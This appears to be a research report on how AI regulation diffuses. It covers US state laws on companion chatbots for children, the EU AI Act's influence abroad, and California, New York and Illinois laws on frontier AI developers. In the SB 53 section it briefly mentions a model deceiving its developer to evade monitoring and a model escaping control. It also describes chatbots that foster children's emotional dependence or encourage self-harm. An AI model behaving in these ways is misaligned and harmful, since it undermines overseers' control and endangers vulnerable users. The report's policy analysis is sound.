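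Advocates for stricter rules circulate model bills too. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) reuses language from enacted laws and proposed bills where it can. A rival model, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), adds independent safety testing before release. Galton's problem arises again here, because two states with the same clause may both have taken it from a lobbyist or a charity.

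Lawmakers in the states that followed California could not have learned much from SB 243's results. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and Washington signed its own law less than three months later. California's first annual reports on how often chatbots refer users to crisis services are not due until after 1 July 2027. The laws in Oregon and Washington do not take effect until January 2027, and those in Idaho and Nebraska until July 2027, according to WashU Law. Lawmakers in these states did know that SB 243 had passed in the state where much of the industry is based, which was evidence that such a law was politically possible.

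### California replaces its own rules

California will have replaced part of SB 243 by the time most of these copies take effect. Newsom signed SB 1119, named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but repeals the earlier law's duties towards known minors (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

Under SB 1119, companies will have to determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. Britain's design code offers a similar choice, and Buffy Wicks, who brought that code to California, co-authored the bill. To determine age, a company starts with information from the user's operating system or app store. If that fails, it uses the method in California's earlier law on addictive social media feeds.

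A company that admits under-18s must switch off push notifications and memory of past conversations by default. It must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across its companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these settings, although 16- and 17-year-olds may continue stored conversations under certain conditions. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering excessively or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support.

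Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, twice the amounts in the state's 2022 design-code law. Independent audits, which legislators dropped from SB 243, become mandatory in 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

Under the statute, a company can respond to a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by either notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must try to notify a parent once it knows that a conversation has led a child to serious self-harm. Lecher reports a stricter rule, that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

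California appears to have no law requiring three-hour break reminders for children between 1 January and 1 July 2027, just as Oregon's version begins. SB 1119 sets no later date for repealing the old duties, so the repeal would take effect on 1 January, as most new Californian laws do. Most of the new duties don't start until 1 July.

States that follow another state's law can also influence the state that went first, and California probably took some wording from its followers. According to a law firm's summary quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, Washington bans soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" with an AI companion. The same phrase appears in California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed almost six months after Washington's law, though both could have used an earlier common text.

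Few politicians opposed the final bill, and even OpenAI supported it. In CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a business coalition had asked in April for changes to the bill but called it an important step in the right direction. ITIF still opposes several of the law's ideas. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends protocols for conversations about suicide but rejects time limits and age checks for all users.

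Courts could still block part of SB 1119, which requires chatbot companies to assess the risk of psychological harm to children. Newsom also signed a new version of California's design code that leaves out the risk assessments federal judges had blocked on free-speech grounds, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Chatbot companies could raise a similar objection to the assessments in SB 1119.

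States have begun to influence Congress too. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced after SB 243, would require child-safety design, parental settings and independent audits. The federal government has not tried to suppress these state laws, although it has threatened foreign ones. The Trump administration asked Congress not to preempt state rules on children's safety with chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

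### Europe and beyond

The EU already regulates some chatbots through social media law. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines under the Digital Services Act mention the risks of chatbots built into online platforms. Standalone chatbots are in a grey area under both EU and British law, according to MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*.

In 2025, a European Parliament committee proposed a minimum age of 16 for both social media and AI companions unless parents consent, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The Commission's draft KIDS Act, by contrast, has no general ban on under-13s using chatbots, but it would make their access depend on parental tools.

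Article 14 of the draft would require providers to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). These duties would cover both companion and general chatbots. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Chatbots embedded in social networks, video platforms or games could not switch on automatically or appear prominently, but this rule would not apply to a standalone chatbot that a child opens deliberately.

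The Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The draft is narrower, since it targets dependency and allows friendly conversation.

The table compares the main American laws with the Commission's draft.

| Law | What it covers | When child protections apply | Main duties | Penalty |
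|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243, since January 2026 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The company knows the user is under 18 | Disclosure, self-harm protocol, breaks every three hours | Private lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | The same chatbots | The user is under 18, or the company has not determined ages | Memory off, time limits, parental controls, audits | Up to $15,000 per child, and private lawsuits for actual harm |
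| Washington, from January 2027 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | The company knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot targets minors | Hourly disclosure, self-harm protocol, no manipulative engagement | Private lawsuits under consumer law |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Systems that simulate a relationship through memory and personal questions | The company has reason to believe the user is a minor | Breaks every three hours, self-harm protocol with further intervention | Private lawsuits |
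| Idaho, from July 2027 | Services that mainly simulate conversation, unless part of other software | The company knows or is reasonably certain the user is under 18 | Disclosure, no unpredictable rewards, no simulated emotional dependence | $1,000 per violation up to $500,000, or actual damages if greater |
| EU KIDS Act, proposed | Companions and general conversational chatbots | Minors can access the chatbot | No designs likely to create dependency, memory off, risk assessment | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

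SB 1119 and the KIDS Act became public in final or draft form within a week of each other, and both restrict chatbot memory with an exception for safety. Roeingh's account of the Commission's reasons uses the phrase "persistent conversational memory", a term defined in SB 1119. The Commission may have read the Californian bill, but engineers and campaigners in both places could have supplied the idea.

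Britain's plans are narrower. According to the law firm CMS, the government said in mid-2026 that chatbots should use effective age checks to keep children from features designed for sexually explicit interaction. Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots. Critics object that the plans would miss companion apps on which users create their own characters and become emotionally dependent on them. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, indicated that wider measures would follow.

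Several governments acted before SB 243 became law, so they could not have copied the finished version. Australia's online safety regulator registered codes in September 2025, a month before Newsom signed the bill. The codes require companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep it from under-18s, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Brazil enacted its digital child-protection statute the same month. It applies to any digital service that children are likely to use, not just chatbots, with fines of up to 50 million reais per violation.

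China's internet regulator could have known about SB 243 when it published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft proposed reminding users after two hours of continuous use and requiring a guardian's consent before a minor could use AI for emotional companionship. But China had already limited children's time on games and social media, so it had its own precedent for much of this.

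### What is known about children and chatbots

Most of these laws assume that chatbots can harm children by encouraging self-harm or emotional dependence. The lawsuits describe very serious cases but cannot show how common they are. Surveys can show how many children use chatbots and for what, but not how chatbots affect them.

In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents for the think tank interface. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds used general AI tools at least weekly, compared with 26 per cent according to parents. Sixteen per cent of this age group regularly used AI companions, although most such services set a minimum age of 13.

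Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14 per cent said they confided in it. This figure is rough because the sample is small. If the survey covered each age equally, it included about 277 children aged 11 and 12, so fewer than 40 of them would have said so.

The benefits are easier to see. Among teenagers familiar with generative AI, 89 per cent named at least one, such as finding information, learning or saving time. These benefits are a good reason for governments to hesitate before copying social media age limits for chatbots, since a ban would also take away a tool that children use for schoolwork.

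Companion chatbots look more worrying than general assistants. Fifty-nine per cent of companion users said they spent more time on them than they wanted, compared with 45 per cent of general AI users. Half of regular companion users felt negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38 per cent of all the teenagers surveyed. Galissaire cautions that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether this or harm caused by the chatbot explains the difference.

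### Where social media rules fit badly

An age-limit law can make its scope fairly clear by listing ten platforms. Companionship is harder to regulate because it is partly a way of using a chatbot. The same general assistant can explain algebra to a teenager and console them when they are lonely. California's definition could cover such an assistant, since Gluck notes that focusing on what a chatbot can do may capture tutors and assistants whose main purpose is something else. Oregon's narrower definition covers fewer ordinary tools but gives companies more room to argue that their product is not a companion.

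Idaho's exemption for chatbots inside other software creates a different gap. In the French survey, 23 per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI embedded in social media, a larger share than used dedicated AI companions. A state that copies this exemption may fail to cover the chatbots that young children are most likely to come across without looking for them. The EU, by contrast, has added extra restrictions for embedded chatbots.

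Governments also borrowed the idea of assessing risks before release. This works reasonably well for detecting whether a chatbot will answer a dangerous question in a single exchange. But a child's dependency on a chatbot may take months to develop, through messages that would each look harmless to a tester. Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and promises always to be there. The KIDS Act would also require monitoring after release, but would exempt micro and small enterprises.

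Switching off a chatbot's memory between conversations makes it less likely to seem like a friend, but may also leave it with no record that a child talked about suicide the day before. California and the Commission both allow memory for safety, and leave companies to decide what they need to store for that purpose.

California's two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a child can move to another company's chatbot when the time runs out. Australia's age limit for social media was weakened by teenagers' reluctance to leave while their classmates stayed. Chatbot rules may not face that problem, because a child who stops talking to a companion chatbot does not lose touch with anyone at school.

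### Have companies changed their products worldwide?

Companies began changing their chatbots before SB 243 took effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a few weeks after the Raines sued and before Newsom signed the law. In October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction, a form of age inference, to decide which users get its stricter settings for under-18s.

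These changes reached users well beyond California, but they are poor evidence of a de facto effect because SB 243 required neither parental controls nor age prediction. The law gave companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages, since its duties towards minors applied only when a company knew that a user was a minor. Lawsuits and bad publicity explain the timing better, although companies may also have expected stricter laws and wanted to show that they could act without them.

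The changes were also uneven. In late 2025, Claude and DeepSeek still did little more than ask users to tick a box saying they were over 18, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, OpenAI has since asked for more harmonised rules across the EU and for Britain. A company that had already decided to apply one standard everywhere would have good reason to want governments to agree on it.

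SB 1119 will be a better test from July 2027, because it requires settings that companies would be unlikely to choose themselves. If OpenAI then switches off memory by default for teenagers in France or Ohio before any law there requires it, California will have had a de facto effect. Companies could instead limit the change to Californians, as platforms have limited account removals to Australians. Gluck expects companies to simplify somewhat, since one that must remind minors in Washington every hour may find it easier to remind all its users.

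### Would other governments have acted anyway?

Many states would probably have regulated companion chatbots in 2026 even without SB 243, because the lawsuits had received national attention and legislators of both parties already wanted to protect children online. New York had done so before SB 243 passed. But a state acting alone probably would not have written Washington's definition or Idaho's combination of clauses, so diffusion explains the design of these laws better than it explains why states passed them.

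It is less clear why states copied the law. Emulation fits how quickly they adopted a law that had no results yet, and they may also have learned from California that companies would tolerate it. Google's role and the rival model bills suggest that many legislators were choosing between texts prepared by interested groups, which the four standard mechanisms do not describe well. Outside the United States, the evidence shows that rules became more similar, but there is little evidence that countries copied one another. Australia and Brazil acted before California, and Britain and the EU were mostly extending laws they already had.

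## The EU AI Act as a model for other countries

Governments on several continents wrote similar chatbot rules with little sign of copying one another. The influence of the EU AI Act should be easier to trace. The European Commission published a draft in 2021, giving other governments years to study it, and European leaders wanted it to influence laws worldwide as their privacy law had. By December 2026, several governments had borrowed its stricter duties for risky uses of AI, though often only in bills. Hardly any had copied its rules for developers of the most powerful models.

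### What the Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few, such as certain manipulative techniques. High-risk uses are legal but carry duties such as managing risks and keeping records. For chatbots and some other systems, the main requirement is disclosure that they are AI, and most remaining uses face few obligations.

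The same technology can fall into different risk categories depending on its purpose. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a bank, where a system that assesses customers' creditworthiness may be high-risk, but one that detects fraud is not high-risk merely because a bank uses it.

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other products. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer of such a model must assess those risks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

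### What researchers expected

In 2022, when the Act was still a draft, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung) forecast that parts of it would spread to other countries both through companies' products (a de facto effect) and through those countries' laws (a de jure effect).

Their de facto forecast built on Bradford's theory. A company that has made a compliant product for Europe is more likely to sell it everywhere if the European market is too large to abandon, the EU's rules are stricter than others, and EU officials can write and enforce them competently. Customers also have to keep buying if compliance makes the product more expensive or less useful, and maintaining two versions has to cost more than selling the compliant one worldwide. A company can easily remove a label from a product sold outside Europe, but maintaining two systems that differ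 from an early stage of development is much harder.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought these conditions held best for medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal software and some biometric systems. They expected less effect on credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. The draft Act had no special rules for general-purpose models, but they thought developers might adapt those models too, so that products built on them would comply.

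Siegmann and Anderljung saw four reasons why other countries might pass laws similar to the EU's. A government might expect the EU's rules to be good, meet them in international negotiations, find that its companies already followed them, or need them for trade. They therefore thought the EU's major trading partners were especially likely to copy the rules. They also thought China, which had adopted EU-inspired laws before, was more likely to do so than the United States.

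*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) predicts that the Act will have less influence than the EU's privacy law. Many countries lack the experts to apply its technical rules. Companies that find the Act burdensome might lobby against similar laws elsewhere, and governments that want digital independence might avoid following the EU.

Almada also described routes that do not depend on companies choosing a single global standard. The EU can train foreign regulators, and it arguably shaped the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI. The Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU, which extends EU law abroad but is not policy diffusion.

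Similar wording can also be misleading evidence that a country copied the Act. The Act's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, so a country with the same definition may have taken it directly from the OECD.

### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea is the clearest example of a country following the EU AI Act. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also known as the AI Framework Act, in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026) writes in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that Korea modelled the law on the EU's but made it less strict.

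Park attributes this choice largely to domestic politics. The science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI. It also had to win over campaigners and progressive legislators who wanted strong safeguards. Korea lacked one of the EU's reasons for a single law, which was to prevent member states from adopting conflicting rules.

Korea drew on Canada as well as the EU. Its term for AI subject to stricter rules, "high-impact AI", comes from a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025 without becoming law. A legal analysis published by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, also finds articles in the Korean law that resemble those in both the EU AI Act and the Canadian bill.

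| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A short list | None |
| Uses with stricter duties | "High-risk" | "High-impact" |
| Training compute that triggers duties for the largest models | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, along with other criteria |
| Fines | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Up to 30 million won (about $20,400) |
| Enforcement | In stages since February 2025, with high-risk duties delayed | Since January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |

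The figures for fines come from The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. The EU's maximum fine for smaller violations is 1 per cent of turnover, which for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $500 million, or roughly 24,500 times the Korean fine. A large developer could treat the Korean fine as trivial, but would still have reason to avoid a public dispute with a regulator.

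Korea's threshold for the largest models is ten times higher than the EU's and matches the figure in a Californian law, so it may have an American source. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that no Korean company was estimated to have trained a model that large by the end of July 2026, so the duties for such models would for now fall on foreign developers. Korea also left out any requirement to report serious incidents, and its law does not mention catastrophic risks such as losing control of a model.

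The ministry said it had followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation", according to the Korean news site Digital Today. It wrote the detailed rules after more than 70 rounds of consultation and told companies it was balancing global trends with the realities of Korea's industry, the legal directory Chambers reported.

Park argues that these detailed rules changed whom the law protects. Suppose a bank buys a system that decides who gets a loan. The law was originally meant to protect the applicant from both the developer and the bank. Under the ministry's rules, the bank can count as a "user" whom the developer must protect, even though the bank may control how the system works in practice. A presidential council has since called for amending the law.

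Korea could not have learned from the EU law's results, because none of the Act's main duties applied yet when the National Assembly voted. Korea's own law was also fully in force before the EU's. Korea might well have passed some AI law without the EU's example, since its legislators introduced the first comprehensive bill in 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, and the Commission published its draft that same year. But emulation is the best explanation for the final Korean law's design, given its structure.

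### Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Japan borrowed much less from the EU AI Act. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and relies on government guidance rather than penalties. It has neither the EU's risk tiers nor its binding duties, though Almada notes that people sometimes describe it as influenced by the EU.

Japan's approach may look weaker than it is because it has no penalties. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's government also requires its suppliers of generative AI to test their products and show that they meet set requirements. This resembles European product-safety law, but it applies only to companies that sell to the government.

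Vietnam passed a general AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It replaced the AI provisions of a law passed six months earlier. Kazakhstan also adopted a general AI law in late 2025. Park groups Vietnam with the EU because both have a single AI law that covers many sectors, whereas countries such as Britain and Israel mostly adapt the rules of each sector.

In Weyland's terms, a single AI law for all sectors is a principle, not a worked-out model. Sharing that principle with the EU is therefore weak evidence that Vietnam or Kazakhstan copied the EU. The timing shows only that both countries could have known the European text. The Commission proposed delaying part of the EU AI Act, but Vietnam still passed its own law three weeks later.

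### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's bill has more in common with the EU Act. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it after a committee of jurists had worked on the subject for a year, according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024). The Senate passed it unanimously on 10 December 2024. The bill would ban systems with "excessive risk" and set stricter rules for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and border control, according to a summary on the Brazilian website Brownpipe. Almada writes that the bill takes its framework from the EU but is meant to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights.

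Brazil would also require developers to pay for copyrighted works they use to train commercial AI, which is stricter than the EU's approach, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. The senators dropped social media algorithms from the high-risk list.

The bill then stalled. The president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, had agreed to a vote on 27 May 2026, but the vote did not happen. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the approaching election. In June, Motta said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill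 and News Copyright*, 2026).

Brazilian regulators have meanwhile written rules for their own sectors. The medical council has banned AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients, and the telecoms regulator requires companies to follow eight principles for AI. These rules have partly filled the gap left by the bill. They may also have made the bill less urgent, as local antismoking laws in the United States sometimes did for state laws.

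Chile's bill also closely follows the EU Act, according to an expert Schwab and colleagues consulted. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. A bill modelled on another jurisdiction's law can have the support of a ministry or a committee and still lack the votes to pass.

### What twenty jurisdictions adopted

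Schwab and colleagues looked for the same pattern more widely, in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including Britain, India, Kenya and Korea. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills relevant to general-purpose AI. They sorted individual provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a thorough search had found nothing.

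The 101 relevant documents contained 382 provisions. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Governments were therefore addressing similar subjects, mostly without legally requiring companies to act.

Other governments had borrowed the EU's high-risk category far more than its category for general-purpose models. Only the EU and Korea had binding rules that required model developers across the whole economy to assess risks. Of 136 provisions on testing, only six were in binding law. In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues count one of the six as a Korean duty on model developers, but they write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. No country outside the EU had a binding incident-reporting duty in force for companies that provide AI models or systems.

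This difference makes practical sense. A country without a major AI developer still has hospitals, banks and employers that use AI, and often a regulator that already supervises them, but it has much less power over how a company in California trains a model. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, concludes that such countries should concentrate on how organisations use AI.

The study's researchers built their categories partly from the EU Act, which biased the study towards finding the EU the most complete. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately and caution against generalising from them. Most importantly, they recorded what each text requires, not where its drafters got the idea, so the study measures convergence and can only suggest diffusion.

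The results also count against part of the 2022 forecast. Britain and Switzerland trade heavily with the EU, yet both prefer rules for particular sectors. Switzerland plans a bill to carry out the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which gives some support to the idea that the EU can influence other countries through international negotiations. China has continued to regulate particular applications, and Park considers a general Chinese AI law unlikely. In the United States, by contrast, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that, according to Almada, American lawyers described as influenced by the EU.

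Agreement among national AI strategies is even looser. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) read 74 national strategies and three regional ones and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each. Seventy-one of the national strategies supported AI research and 68 endorsed ethical AI. Fewer than 30 focused on laws and regulation, and only 23 included human rights among their goals.

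The EU Act can't explain most of this agreement, because 49 countries had published a strategy by the end of 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act. Faveri and Bhasin left out strategies that were not available in English. A strategy is also only a statement of intent, and almost any government can endorse "ethical AI" because the phrase commits it to little.

### Do companies follow the Act outside Europe?

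There is less evidence about companies than about laws. Okoro and Radeljić studied how the Act could affect businesses in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. A company in Lagos that calculates credit scores for a European lender may fall under the Act directly. Other companies may have to meet similar requirements because a European customer writes them into a contract or buys only from suppliers that can document their testing.

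These routes are plausible, but Okoro and Radeljić worked from legal texts and hypothetical business cases and did not measure how many African companies had changed their products. Even a company that documents its testing for a European bank may not do the same for customers at home.

Researchers disagree about whether this separation is also possible for the largest models. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument for each side. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only European customers the full documentation, which costs little because building the model is the expensive part. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would be expensive.

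Both arguments can be right about different duties. A company can easily limit a risk report to Europe. If it trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, it has little reason to train another version without that safeguard. But developers may want such safeguards anyway, so finding them worldwide would not prove that the EU caused them.

### The EU revises its own model

The EU was amending the Act while other governments were copying it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act and delay its duties for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months. Many of those duties had been due to start in August 2026. The EU adopted the package in 2026.

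The amendments thus postponed the high-risk rules, the part of the Act that other countries had borrowed most. Governments that wanted to see how those rules worked in practice would have to wait longer. The delay showed that the rules were hard to put into operation, but not whether they protect people.

The EU's most detailed rules for general-purpose models are in a voluntary code of practice, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to apply such a code to every developer. A country that copied only the Act would therefore get a general duty to assess risks without the instructions for carrying it out.

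### American pressure and fears about investment

American pressure may have contributed to the EU's change of course. Vice President J.D. Vance criticised European AI regulation as excessive at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the Commission proposed the Omnibus nine months later. But the Commission also had its own reasons. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had called for simpler digital rules in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Park mentions both Draghi and the Paris summit, but the order of events cannot show which mattered more.

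The evidence for pressure on Korea is thinner. The International Trade Administration (2025), part of the US Commerce Department, called the Korean law a "potential regulatory challenge" for American companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) urged Korea to narrow its definition of AI. The agency's later guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, mostly explains how to comply, including when a foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea. The warning, lobbying and compliance guide fall well short of the standard for coercion that Simmons and colleagues set.

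Evidence of worries about investment is much easier to find than evidence of competition between governments. Fifty-nine of the 74 national strategies aimed to make the country a leader in AI. Brazilian technology companies warned that the copyright duty would drive model training abroad and undermine 23 billion reais of government investment in AI. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* reported that Korean startups warned about the cost of compliance. These statements show that politicians were hearing about competitiveness, but they are not evidence that any government changed its rules in response to a rival's.

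Korea's softer rules come closest. Park links them partly to a worldwide move towards lighter regulation and to the government's ambition to make Korea one of the top three AI powers. But the ministry may have been responding to complaints at home or following a new international trend, without fearing that a particular company would leave.

### Can other countries enforce a borrowed law?

Critics of the EU's influence argue that its rules may not suit countries with different economies, social norms and enforcement capacity. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) surveys these concerns for much of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, shares some language with the EU Act but sorts risks differently. It includes threats to African values and knowledge, as well as environmental damage,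 which it treats as a major risk partly because AI can produce electronic waste and data centres can strain water supplies.

Schwab and colleagues nonetheless found that draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria contained some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. Kenya's 2026 bill would have a regulator accredit the people who audit AI systems. The regulator would need staff who can judge an auditor's work, and such experts are scarce even in rich countries. If it cannot hire them, the law may produce certificates without making anyone safer.

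Writing a technical law from scratch also takes expertise, so a small ministry can benefit from borrowing definitions and procedures that a larger one has already worked out. Companies that follow the EU Act will spend less to comply with a similar law, and regulators that use the same terms can more easily learn from one another's cases.

Korea's experience weakens this argument but does not refute it. Its ministry borrowed partly to save time and simplified the duties. The result was confusion over whom the law protects, even though Korea has far more administrative capacity than most countries that might do the same. Park advises other countries to keep the roles of developers, users and affected people distinct even in a simpler law, and to rely on international technical standards instead of leaving important terms vague.

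Almada raises another risk, that many countries could depend on the same concepts and find them outdated at the same time. For example, if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, every law with the same compute threshold will fail to cover them.

### What the EU's example changed

Many of these governments would probably have tried to regulate AI even without the EU's example. The EU's influence is clearest in how they designed their rules, particularly in Korea's law and the Brazilian and Chilean bills.

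Emulation best explains that influence, though the convenience of a finished text also helped. Brazil's Senate and Korea's National Assembly both voted too early to learn from the Act's results. Governments may be able to learn from experience once European regulators start enforcing the high-risk rules, but those that copied the original Act will first have to decide whether to copy the delays and amendments too.

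## American state laws on frontier AI developers

Three American states have used nearly the same words in their laws on developers of the most powerful AI models, whereas hardly any country has copied the EU's rules for these developers. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. In March 2026, New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and Illinois passed a third version that summer. The drafts are public, so anyone can follow one text through several legislatures.

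### What California requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), imposes its heaviest duties only on large frontier developers, whose revenue was over $500 million in the previous year.

The law aims to prevent catastrophes. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

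The main duties are:

- A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft.
- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments.
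- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt.
- A developer must not silence or punish employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. This protection covers only staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents.

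Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.002 per cent of revenue.

California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company can comply easily by promising little. But the state does not have to decide how to make a model safe, which experts still dispute, and companies can no longer quietly ignore what they have published.

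### How New York came to match California

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and placed duties on companies that provide computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then wrote SB 53.

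New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, and that version was closer to SB 1047. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Governor Kathy Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten through a procedure peculiar to New York. The governor signs a bill in return for legislators' promise to pass a second one with the changes she wants, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains. Hochul has done this with about one in seven bills. She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Andrews reports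 in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original text with California's, often word for word. It even repeats the clause that a fall in the value of a company's equity does not count as lost property. New York also seems to have copied a cross-reference that no longer fits. California's law keeps companies' summaries of risks from their internal use of AI confidential, and cites the section that requires companies to submit them. New York moved that requirement to a different section, but its confidentiality clause still cites the section that corresponds to California's. This is hard to explain except by copying, as is the unneeded definition that Arkansas kept in its pornography law.

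Some small changes in wording could matter. California asks a company to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each subject, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. That gives New York a better argument against a vague framework.

New York's RAISE Act kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amendment created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so New York will have a specialised regulator, which California lacks. Large developers must tell this office who owns them and pay a share of its costs. The final act omits the ban on releasing dangerous models and the whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier versions.

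### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) describes it as modelled on the laws of California and New York. Unlike those laws, it requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

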